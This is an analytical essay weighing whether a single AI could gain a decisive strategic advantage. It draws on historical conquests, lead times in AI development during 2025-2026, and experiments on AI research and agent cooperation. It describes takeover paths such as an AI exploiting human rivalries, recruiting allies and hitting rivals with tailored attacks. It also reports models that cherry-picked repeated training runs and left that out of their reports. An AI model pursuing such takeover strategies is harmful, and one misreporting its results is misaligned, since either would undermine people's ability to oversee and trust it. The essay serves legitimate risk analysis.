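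Britain's eightfold rise also fell short of domination, since its share of world output never came near half. An eightfold rise gives a country half of world output only if it starts with more than 6 percent. Davidson's calculation gives the United States a majority only because it starts with about a quarter.

However, a small economy may find it easier to grow rapidly because it can sell to a much larger world, while a country that already produces a quarter of the world's output has less room to do so. Britain's experience is therefore good evidence that a new technology can greatly increase one country's share of output, but weaker evidence that this share could grow past half. Britain also had to share world power with other states even when it was the leading industrial economy.

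### Cortés and Pizarro

The Spanish conquests of the sixteenth century look more like a takeover by a small group. A member of Grace's reading group gave them as an example of decisive strategic advantage. A few hundred men with better technology had defeated empires of millions, first under Hernán Cortés in Mexico and then under Francisco Pizarro in Peru. Because it had happened twice, the member thought it was not a fluke.

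Other members objected that technology was only part of the explanation. The Spaniards killed their opponents' leaders or took them hostage. They accidentally brought diseases to which they were immune and the local people were not. They also had many more than a few hundred fighters, because people who resented the Aztec and Inca rulers joined them, wrongly expecting to be better off afterward.

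Kokotajlo replied that an AI could find allies too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one side and somehow ending up in charge. His reply exposes a weakness in the theory that rivals would unite against a leader. Many of the people who joined Cortés were more worried about the Aztecs than about the Spanish. An AI that looked weak could exploit existing quarrels in the same way, and its allies might not see it as the main threat until it was too late to stop it.

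The role of disease is harder to apply to AI. The Spaniards did not plan the epidemics, and an AI could not count on similar luck. It might create a disease deliberately, but that would kill people without disabling other AIs. Another member of the group suggested a closer parallel in computer security, where systems can resist common viruses but not attacks tailored to them. An AI would have to find or create a vulnerability to such attacks in each important rival.

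Two successes are also weaker evidence than they seem, because both conquerors came from the same country with similar weapons and diseases, and Pizarro could learn from what Cortés had done. Looking only at famous conquests also leaves out the small expeditions that failed.

The Spanish conquests also did not lead to rule by one person. Spanish rivals murdered Pizarro in 1541, and Spain had to compete with other European powers. An AI with perfectly loyal parts could avoid Pizarro's fate, but it would still have to deal with rivals as advanced as itself. The conquests are therefore a better precedent for AIs overpowering people than for one AI overpowering other AIs.

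### The American nuclear monopoly

During its nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, the United States could in theory have threatened to destroy the industry behind any rival nuclear program. Instead, it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which it would have given up its monopoly and a United Nations agency would have taken over uranium and thorium mining and nuclear technology. The permanent members of the Security Council would also have lost their vetoes on nuclear matters, so none could block action against its own violations. Stalin saw that other countries could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies, and rejected the plan.

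Perhaps the American nuclear monopoly didn't lead to a world government because it wasn't a decisive advantage. A member of Grace's reading group thought the United States could have attacked Soviet cities with its first few bombs, quickly built more, and dominated the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had good air defenses in 1945 and had already recovered from losing much of its army and most of its manufacturing capacity to Germany in 1941 and 1942. Losing a few cities might only have provoked it to overrun the rest of Europe.

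The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, yet it did not come to dominate the world. Its lead may have been too small, or the lead may have been large enough and the United States chose not to use it. The first explanation counts against the premise that a leading AI would have a large enough advantage to dominate, and the second counts against the premise that it would use that advantage. Since each explanation counts against only one premise, a skeptic can't use this case as full evidence against both.

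Bostrom replies that an AI might lack the moral limits and caution that hold people back, but this addresses only the second interpretation. In his view, the toll of conquering the world with nuclear weapons would have been "almost unthinkably large", but a leader with far better technology might be able to disarm every other country at the press of a button without hurting anyone, or even persuade their populations to lay down their weapons.

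An AI might also take greater risks than a country would. A member of Grace's group imagined offering the United States even odds of supremacy or destruction. He expected the country to refuse, but thought an AI seeking the resources of the reachable universe might accept.

These differences would make a takeover attempt more likely, but an AI might not have all of them. The failure of the Baruch Plan also suggests that restraint only partly explains why the United States didn't use its nuclear monopoly to dominate the world. The United States proposed a world authority over nuclear weapons, but the plan failed because the Soviet Union didn't trust the terms. An AI that tried to take control by agreement could run into the same problem.

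Grace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world, any small group within it would have struggled to do so. The president needed the cooperation of generals, factory workers and Congress. The example is therefore a weaker guide to what an AI could do, though an AI would first have to replace these people or win them over.

### How long leads in strategic technology have lasted

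Bostrom used six Cold War technologies, including the atomic bomb, to estimate realistic leads. His data also show when a third country acquired each one.

| Technology | First country | Lag of the other superpower | Third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | 49 months | Britain, 1952 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | 36 months | Britain, 1957 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | 4 months | France, 1965 |
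| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | 1 month | China, 2003 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | 4 months | Britain, 1968 |
| Missile with several independent warheads | United States, 1970 | 60 months | Britain, 1979 |

The median lag between the superpowers was 20 months, but third countries took between 5 and 42 years. So each technology had very few leading competitors, and one close rival was enough to end the leader's monopoly. Bostrom notes that followers often benefited from spying and public information, and that just seeing an invention work can encourage others to develop it.

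Technological leads used to last much longer than they do now. China kept the secret of silk for more than two thousand years. Bostrom thinks mathematical discoveries may be a better comparison for AI than bombs and rockets, because they don't require new factories. British government cryptographers knew two of the main ideas behind modern encryption by the early 1970s and kept them strictly secret, but their lead lasted only a few years because academics discovered the same ideas independently in 1976 and 1978.

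It is unclear how these lags would apply to a much faster economy. When output doubles every 15 years, it grows by about 21 percent in 49 months. If output doubled every month and lags shrank in proportion, a 49-month lag would become about eight days, and output would still grow by 21 percent during the lag. If the lag stayed at 49 months, output would double 49 times before the follower caught up. We can't tell from the historical record which is closer to the truth, because both inventing and copying have always depended on people. Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about this same question.

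### Forecasts and polls

People who have estimated the chance that one AI would dominate the world have usually answered slightly different questions. Hanson wrote in 2008 that he and Yudkowsky disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put it below 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent. Hanson's question is partly out of date because developers now train AIs rather than coding them by hand. It also excludes an AI that rose to power gradually or through a merger.

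Barnett's 10 percent figure covers takeovers by a united group as well as by one AI, and Bostrom's view that a singleton is more likely than not also allows for a world government run by humans. Averaging these estimates would therefore make no sense.

In 2014, Grace asked her reading group, "Do you think an AI project will obtain a decisive strategic advantage?" Only a few people answered. One thought no project probably would, because people would shut the AI down early enough. Another thought a single AI would very probably gain such an advantage eventually, even if not at first, because its control would be stable over billions of years. Grace remarked that few people believed one project would get to dictate the future, and that those who didn't often doubted AI would improve so quickly.

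Another, more recent informal poll, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026), asked EA Forum readers how far they agreed with several statements, including that "multipolar worlds will compete away >90% of net value" that would otherwise survive. That statement concerns how good a world with several powers would be, rather than how likely one AI is to dominate. One respondent who strongly agreed also described a multipolar world as the one "we're steering towards", while another thought that smart AIs could negotiate to avoid the waste. Because respondents chose to take part, the poll can't show what AI researchers in general believe, even about the value of a multipolar world.

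### What no past ruler could do

None of the people, companies or states in these comparisons could copy themselves or redesign their own minds. Conquerors have always needed other people to command their armies and collect their taxes, and those people could betray them. Hanson himself expects machine minds to change this. He wrote in IEEE Spectrum that the first computer copy of a human brain might cost billions of dollars to build, the next only millions, and the millionth perhaps thousands or less. Owners could train a few machines intensively and make many copies of the best.

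Copying AI models could therefore remove one of the main limits on how much power a single ruler can hold, but it could also help rivals. A spy could not have copied the Manhattan Project's scientists, but someone who stole an AI model would have a workforce as skilled as the leader's, limited only by the number of chips available to run it.

Yudkowsky thinks self-improvement makes most historical comparisons useless, because nothing in the past has worked the same way. Hanson replied that every event is new in its details, and that useful comparisons ignore the details that don't matter. How hard a hammer hits, for example, depends on its length and the weight of its head, but not on its color. He also warned that people who dislike an outside view usually say that their own case is exceptional, as they did during the dot-com boom.

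Both have a point, and their views can be combined by treating a reference class as a starting estimate and then adjusting it. Suppose someone starts with a 5 percent chance that one AI will dominate, based on the distribution of wealth and power. They then learn something about self-improvement that is five times as likely to be true if one AI will dominate as if none will. Their estimate should rise to about 21 percent. Someone who started at 50 percent, based on the origin of life, should rise to 83 percent on the same evidence. These numbers are only illustrative, but the evidence about AI itself would have to be much stronger before the choice of reference class stopped mattering.

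## How leads among AI developers have behaved in 2025 and 2026

The argument that one AI will dominate starts with one system getting ahead of the others. AI companies now compete closely enough to provide direct evidence about that step, though over a much shorter period than the history of bombs or empires. In public rankings, first place has changed hands and the leader has seldom been far ahead. But public rankings leave out the strongest models, and the gap in computing power between the United States and China looks much larger than the gap in test scores.

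### First place in October and November 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their developers, combines results from several kinds of task into a score called the Intelligence Index. When it launched the fifth version on October 27, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was in first place, one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A day later, Google took the lead with Gemini 4 Carbon, which only selected users could try (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). By the middle of November, Anthropic was in front again with Claude Fable 5.2, which has a score of 65 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*).

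| Date | First place | Second place | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 27 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), 58 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), 57 | 1 point |
| October 28 | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google), 59 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), 58 | 1 point |
| November 17 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic), 65 | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI), 62 | 3 points |

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a five-point gain over the earlier Astra's 57, which gives OpenAI's model a score of 62. A day later, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, which came third with 61 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). That put three companies within four points of each other.

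Anthropic's record over a longer period looks more like a lasting lead. In April 2026 it shared first place with Google and OpenAI, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. A different Anthropic model was first in late July, early September and late September. Anthropic has therefore led for much of the second half of the year, losing first place for less than three weeks. But the second premise of the argument requires the leader's margin to keep growing, and Anthropic's did not.

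A developer that falls behind can catch up quickly, as Google did. It went more than seven months without releasing a large new model, and its previous one, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had fallen to 30 points on the version of the index used in September. Its next large model, Argon, scored 53, level with OpenAI's best, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Google probably didn't make all that progress just before the release. One of its smaller models had already reached 41, and the company must have been developing Argon while it appeared to be falling behind, so gaps in a public ranking partly reflect when companies release their models.

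### How much the choice of tests matters

GPT-6 Astra scored 61 in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) at the beginning of September, 53 at the end of that month, and 57 in late October, each time on a different version of the tests. It trailed Anthropic's best model by five points on both September versions and by only one point on the October version. Anyone who compared these margins without noticing that the tests had changed would conclude that OpenAI had nearly caught up.

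The new tests had the opposite effect for Chinese developers. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) grew from 3 points to 12. One possible reason is that 60 percent of the new index relies on private questions or answers, which developers can't train on, by accident or on purpose. The new tests are also harder.

Easy questions can make a large difference in ability look smaller. One of the tests draws on 70 research-level physics questions, but Artificial Analysis now leaves out the 30 that seven leading models solved on every attempt. GPT-6 Astra solves 72 percent of the remaining 40, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, solves 45 percent, a gap of 27 points. If both models solved all 30 easy questions, their scores on the full set would be about 84 and 69 percent, a gap of 15 points.

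Different indexes can also rank different models first. The research group Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra first with 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 second with 164, as Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Artificial Analysis ranked the two models in the reverse order. In Epoch's figures, Astra led in mathematics and Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Five companies each had the top score on at least one of the nine tests in the October index. Moonshot, for example, led on a test of work in a computer terminal.

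This variety makes it less likely that one company is ahead at everything, but an AI wouldn't need to be ahead at everything to dominate. A large lead in hacking or AI research might be enough to disable or outgrow rivals, and an average over nine tests could hide such a lead.

Scores also depend on how much computing power a model uses for each task. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which costs ten times as much. Claude Fable 5.2 scores four points higher than Gemini 4 Neon but costs about $27 per task, compared with $6 for Neon. For some purposes, such as trying many research ideas at once, running about four times as many tasks on Neon for the same money might be worth more than the four points.

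### How many months Chinese and open-weight models are behind

The leaders' rate of improvement gives a rough way to convert gaps in test scores into months. The top score on the fifth version of the index rose from 58, for a model released in late September, to 65 in mid-November, or about 3.5 points a month. In late October the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 46 points, 12 behind the leader, which at that rate would make it three to four months behind. Artificial Analysis counted Kimi as open-weight although Moonshot had not yet released it for download. The best models that people could already download, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu, had 32 points and were about seven months behind.

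Measuring the pace over a longer period gives shorter lags. Gemini 3.1 Pro shared first place in April, and by late September it was 28 points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*. If the leading score rose by 28 points in about five and a half months, it rose roughly 5 points a month, and the two lags shrink to a little over two months and about five months. This calculation mixes two versions of the index, and the other April leaders might have scored higher than Gemini on the newer tests. A reasonable estimate is that the best Chinese model was two to four months behind in late October, and the best downloadable models five to seven.

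Results differ when people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports such votes on the Arena platform for the second week of November. Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,526 points, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had 1,487. On the Elo scale, a 39-point gap means that users would prefer Carbon to Kimi K3 about 56 percent of the time. Yet Claude Opus 4.7, a joint leader in April, was still ahead of every Chinese model, so by this measure the Chinese models trailed by more than six months. The votes reflect what users like, and most users rarely ask questions that reveal differences between the strongest models.

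These lags are all shorter than 20 months, the median lag between the superpowers in Bostrom's six Cold War cases of strategic technologies. Even the lag for downloadable models, which anyone with enough hardware can run and modify, is well below that.

### How rivals catch up

Followers can use methods that other developers publish. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through problems step by step, about four months after OpenAI first showed a model of this kind. OpenAI had kept its method secret, but DeepSeek published its own, which other developers could then use.

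Employees who change companies also bring knowledge with them, including which experiments failed, and this can save a competitor months of work. Meta hired researchers from OpenAI and other competitors in 2025. In November 2026 its Muse Wonder ranked third in the Arena votes. It is hard to tell how much the new employees contributed to that result, since Meta also spent heavily on computing power.

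Distillation is easier to document. A developer sends questions to a strong "teacher" model, discards the bad answers, and trains a weaker "student" model on the rest. The student learns to produce similar answers without access to the teacher's internal numbers. Leading companies distill their own models. Google, for example, has been working on a distilled version of Gemini 4 Carbon that would be cheap enough to offer to a billion people.

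Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, recruitment notices and other documents and found that the use of American models to train Chinese ones was spreading from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a second OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual training examples to improve a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In 2025, Alibaba's own researchers used OpenAI models to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then scored and refined it before training smaller models. A project from February 2026 distilled a more complicated skill, planning how several AI agents should divide up a programming problem.

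A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that querying American models appeals to companies short of computing power because they can reuse the result of one expensive query. After an American developer has paid to discover how to solve a hard problem, a follower can pay once to see the solution. This is an example of the diffusion that Davidson and Gan include in their economic models.

Sources disagree about how much of the Chinese catch-up comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The US government wants to restrict distillation, and people close to Chinese companies have reason to emphasize those companies' own achievements. The published distillation projects don't settle the question,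 since they mostly involve narrow skills and teacher models that were no longer the best available.

Distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, so a developer that relies mainly on it will tend to stay behind. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too much would leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs. Distillation also requires access to the leading model. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors, but these terms are hard to enforce while millions of people can use the models. A company that kept its best model to itself would almost completely prevent others from distilling it.

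### The gap in computing power

A follower that has copied a model still needs chips to run it. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) compares one of China's largest AI data centers, Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The Horinger site has about 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Epoch attributes the difference to chips. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and Huawei's best chips use more electricity for the same work.

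Colossus 2 could therefore run about 14 copies of a model for every one Horinger could run. If AI research depends on having a large automated workforce, a Chinese company that stole the leader's best model might still fall behind. Chips also take much longer to copy than software. This gap in computing power is the best current evidence that a lead could persist even if ideas spread freely.

The comparison is between countries rather than companies, and it covers only two sites, though a country can divide its work among many. Several American developers have access to very large amounts of computing power, so China's shortage makes dominance by an American bloc more plausible but is little evidence that one American company would outgrow the others. In November, the US government announced further restrictions on chip sales to China, which could widen the gap. Reuters points out that distillation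 could weaken the effect of such restrictions, but it mainly reduces the cost of acquiring skills, and a developer still needs chips to use those skills on a large scale.

### Models the public cannot see

Public rankings compare only the models that companies have chosen to release. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones. These models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and many employees doubt that the companies can release them safely. Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

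An important reason to think that rankings understate leads is that they compare only released models. Suppose two companies release equally good models on the same day, but one has released its best work and the other has kept back a finished model that puts it six months ahead. The ranking shows a tie, but the second company can already use the stronger model in its research. Outsiders would learn of the lead only when the company released the model or did something visible with it.

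Competitors also find it harder to catch up with an unreleased model, because they can't distil it, study its behavior or see which abilities are now possible. They could still steal it or hire people who worked on it. But much of the catching up in 2025 and 2026 happened while leaders were selling access to their best models, which they may stop doing.

The Axios report does not show that one company is ahead of the rest, because it names two companies with powerful hidden models and doesn't compare those models. Google also gave only selected users access to Carbon at first. If all the leading companies hold back models of similar strength, the hidden race may be as close as the public one. The report is stronger evidence of a growing gap between these companies and everyone else, including developers that depend on copying public models.

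### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

A lead is most likely to grow if the leader's AI helps to build its successor. Developers have begun to report how far this has gone, and their accounts appear to conflict. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

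In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend result to more computing power and organizational investment. Yet in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

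Anthropic estimated how much of the work AI leads, while Google DeepMind looked at how fast its models improved. AI can lead a large share of the work and still speed up progress only slightly. If AI did 26 percent of a research process instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole process would run only 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74). If the 12 percent of code changes at Google that needed no human help took no time, the speed-up would be 1.14 times. The true gains from these shares would be smaller, because AI work takes time and people have to check it.

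The same arithmetic makes the present figures a poor guide to later ones. At a share of 50 percent, the process runs twice as fast, and at 90 percent it runs ten times as fast, so most of the acceleration comes near the end. Anthropic's share went from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, so a modest speed-up in 2026 could be followed soon by a very large one. But the remaining work may be the hardest to automate. In Epoch AI's test of automated research, the models fell well short of a method that people had invented, which supports some caution.

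Kavukcuoglu's remark is harder to reconcile with his company's earlier report. The situation may have changed in the few weeks between the two, when Google released several models. He may also have used "recursive self-improvement" loosely to mean any use of AI in building AI, while the report was about whether progress had departed from its trend. An interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, but he presumably knew about newer work that the October figures didn't cover.

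So far, greater reported automation hasn't gone with faster gains. Between late September and mid-November, Google's best score on the fifth version of the index rose by 11 points, from Argon's 50 to Neon's 61, while Anthropic's rose by 7, even though Google reported no significant speed-up from AI. Two months is a short period, and Google may have found it easier to gain points because it started lower. Still, if Anthropic's use of Claude had already given it a decisive advantage in research, its public lead over Google would probably have grown, unless the gains went into models it hasn't released.

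### Why a close race might not stay close

At a pace of 3.5 points a month, the three leading companies were about five weeks apart in mid-November. That makes it hard to argue that one developer already has a large publicly visible lead, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen after one of them built a superintelligence.

If progress became ten times as fast and the second company stayed a month behind, the leader would be ahead by ten months of progress at today's pace, or about 35 points if the index could measure that far. In October and November, the leading model was about that far ahead of the best downloadable ones. Whether the gap would widen like this depends on how much copying also sped up, which Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about. The present record can't settle their dispute, because people still do most of the research and copying.

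The conditions that kept the race close could disappear before an intelligence explosion begins. Followers have benefited from published methods, employees who change jobs and public access to strong models. A company that expected its next model to be decisive would have good reason to restrict all three. Its competitors would have the same reason to look for other ways to catch up, including theft, and governments might not allow one company to keep such a model to itself. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is therefore stronger against the claim that some developer will enter an intelligence explosion with a long lead than against the claim that a short lead could grow once the explosion had begun.

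## What experiments with current AI systems show

Developers' own figures give some idea of how much research AI already does, but they don't show whether AI could continue that research without people. Outside researchers have started to test this directly, and their experiments bear on the premise that a leader's AI could widen its lead by improving itself. Other researchers have put AI agents in situations where each could gain by cheating the other. Those experiments bear on the premise that many AIs would act as one.

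### An attempt to rediscover a training method

Epoch AI tested whether models could invent something as useful as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The test used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the SDPO paper. Epoch gave each model 3,000 hours of AI chip time, cut off its internet access, and asked for a new training technique that would beat a strong existing one. The models had to do everything from coming up with an idea to running the experiments and deciding when to stop.

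On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15 percent when Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of time. Sol also seems to have copied the method from older techniques it knew. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Fable 5 and Sol both repeated almost the same training run and reported the best scores, although their transcripts show that both recognized this would inflate the results. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol left them out. If scores on identical runs vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points too high on average. A company that has to check every result carefully enough to catch this can improve its AI only as fast as its checkers work. If it doesn't check, it may base its next model on changes that only appeared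 to help because of chance.

While Epoch was finishing the study, OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Both showed signs of having memorized the SDPO paper, which was probably in their training data, so their scores didn't measure whether they could invent the method. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after several failed experiments. Epoch also gave the original Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of the three models matched the human result.

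Those failures matter for followers as well as leaders. Davidson expects AI to speed up copying at least as much as invention, because someone who copies starts with more clues. Fable 5 had the whole paper and still fell short, so in 2026 AI could not yet reliably copy a published method by itself. Astra's better score fits Davidson's reasoning, but Astra is also a newer model, and the two effects are hard to separate.

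This was a test of one technique, with very few attempts. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but also that progress has been exceptionally fast and that models from a year earlier would have done much worse.

### Six days on an unpublished paper

A model working on a training method can check its ideas against a score, but much research has no such score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how a model that works with tables of data could detect that new data differ from what it has seen. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credits for experiments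 to answer each question and write a paper. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same problems, then graded the results.

Reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including reviewing the literature, repairing crashing machines and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

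The agents lacked judgment. They began with reasonable ideas, close to the human authors' own, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and dropped them. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When it reviewed its own drafts, it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but it responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Both agents left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

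Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. Still, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

A bigger uncertainty is how much AI progress depends on open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know, and list experiments where agents beat human results on narrower tasks, such as training a small language model faster. AI's results are far more impressive on problems where a computer can check the answer. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues mention two examples in *From AGI to ASI* (2026): a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. If most improvements to AI come from raising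 well-defined scores, AI's poor research judgment may not slow progress much, even if people still have to choose the questions.

If AI were already driving its own improvement, people should be finding more efficient computer methods much faster than before. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examines public records of several kinds of discovery. It found that discovery had accelerated sharply for software vulnerabilities and somewhat in mathematics, but not dramatically for more efficient computer methods. The records leave out anything that AI companies have kept to themselves, which is where a leader's advantage would be.

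By November, METR was reporting that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026), so the evidence from the summer's failures may already be out of date. Those failures still suggest that AI self-improvement depended on human researchers at the time, and a company that needs its researchers is vulnerable to their leaks and resignations. It is much less clear how long that dependence will last. Genewein and colleagues think obstacles will eventually slow the automation of AI research, but say nobody knows when.

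### Whether agents cooperate without being made to

For many AIs to act as one, each has to give up gains it could make at the others' expense. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games that offer such gains, in every combination of players. In its version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 2 points each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing.

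In games played only once, all the recent models consistently defected, regardless of their size or whether they reasoned before answering. Tewolde and colleagues also cite earlier findings that models with stronger reasoning cooperate less.

They then changed the rules in four ways. Players could meet the same partner repeatedly, see how a new partner had behaved before, let a mediator choose for them, or sign contracts that moved points from one to the other. Contracts and mediators produced the most cooperation. If a contract makes a lone defector give its partner 2 points, for example, the defector ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2, so each player does better by cooperating whatever the other does. Repeated play was much less effective when partners varied.

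This gives some support to the idea that AIs with different goals could work together, because the models cooperated for selfish reasons. Cooperation even became more common when the researchers simulated competition in which successful strategies spread. But the experimenters supplied an unbreakable contract and an incorruptible mediator, which rival superintelligences would have to create themselves. The theory of merging has the same problem of trust.

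### Copies, near-copies and strangers

Copies of one model might cooperate without a contract if each expected the other to make the same choice. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested this reasoning in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* They told nine models how similar the other player in a prisoner's dilemma was to them, from 0 to 100 percent, and collected ten decisions for each setting.

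| Model | No mention of similarity | As the stated similarity rises |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Defects | Reaches full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80% similarity |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Defects | Cooperates 70% of the time at 80% similarity, then falls back to 0 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Defects | Never cooperates |
| GPT-4o (2024) | Mixes both choices | Cooperates slightly more |

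It makes sense to start cooperating at around 60 to 80 percent similarity. With the payoffs from CoopEval, a player should cooperate above 50 percent similarity if it expects a partner who doesn't match its choice to defect. If it expects such a partner to choose the opposite of what it chooses, the threshold is 75 percent. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat its partner as a separate decision-maker even at 100 percent similarity, and on that view defecting is always better.

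The experiment varied a number in the instructions, not the players, so it is only indirect evidence about copies. Kundu and colleagues cite a more direct comparison by Za, Panos and Cuheln, in which cooperation depended on whether an agent expected its partner to reason the same way, not on whether they were the same model. Cooperation may therefore fail between copies and succeed between different models.

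Different models may also readily judge each other to be similar. When they read one another's reasoning and rated the similarity themselves, they gave high scores and cooperated more consistently than when they received a score calculated by a fixed rule. This supports the view that rival AIs would recognize a common way of thinking. However, the Gemini and Claude models also responded to scores that were pure noise. A rival could presumably pretend to be similar in order to exploit them, so this trust might not survive among agents with a lot to gain from betrayal.

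Cooperation based on similarity became very difficult with more than two players. If each of 20 other agents independently has a 95 percent chance of making the same choice, the chance that they all do is 36 percent. Exact copies would avoid this problem, but Kundu and colleagues point out that an exact copy needs the same model, supporting software and instructions. Hundreds of thousands of copies doing different jobs would not be exact copies in this sense.

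It is hard to predict how more capable systems would behave. Kundu and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that more capable models tend to look more favorably on evidential decision theory, which recommends cooperating with a near-copy of oneself. Models with stronger reasoning also seem more likely to defect in ordinary games. If both trends continued, superintelligences might cooperate with minds like their own and exploit everyone else, which would be bad for people.

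In most larger experiments, agents have not had separate interests to reconcile. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that no true society of AI agents exists yet. They say one would need large numbers of autonomous agents with their own objectives, shared rules and lasting interactions. A team in which one agent plans a program, another writes it and a third reviews it doesn't qualify, because all three serve a single goal. The studies they review had mixed results. Agents in simulated markets divided the customers among themselves without being told to collude, while agents that started out identical drifted into distinct roles. The second result shows that copies don't necessarily stay the same, although having different roles doesn't mean having conflicting goals.

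None of these experiments tested a merger. The agents could not inspect each other's goals, build a joint successor or hand over what they owned, and a superintelligence might be able to do all three. A model that cooperates for 2 points in a game also has nothing to lose if it misjudges its partner, whereas an AI that gave up its independence might lose everything it cared about. The defections and the cooperation are therefore both weak evidence about whether superintelligences would unite.

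### Arguments inside a single model

Even a single model may be less unified than it looks. Reasoning models write out a long train of thought before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) found that this train of thought often reads like an argument among several people. They collected answers to 8,262 problems from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and several conventional models, and had another AI look for signs of conversation.

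After adjusting for length, the share of answers in which R1 posed and answered its own questions was 35 percentage points higher than for a conventional model built on the same base. The share in which it shifted perspective was 21 points higher. In one chemistry problem, the judge identified five voices, including a skeptic who kept rechecking assumptions. The judge was fairly good at telling speakers apart. It assigned 82 percent of the text to the right person in transcripts of human debates with two speakers and the names removed, and 69 percent when there were four speakers.

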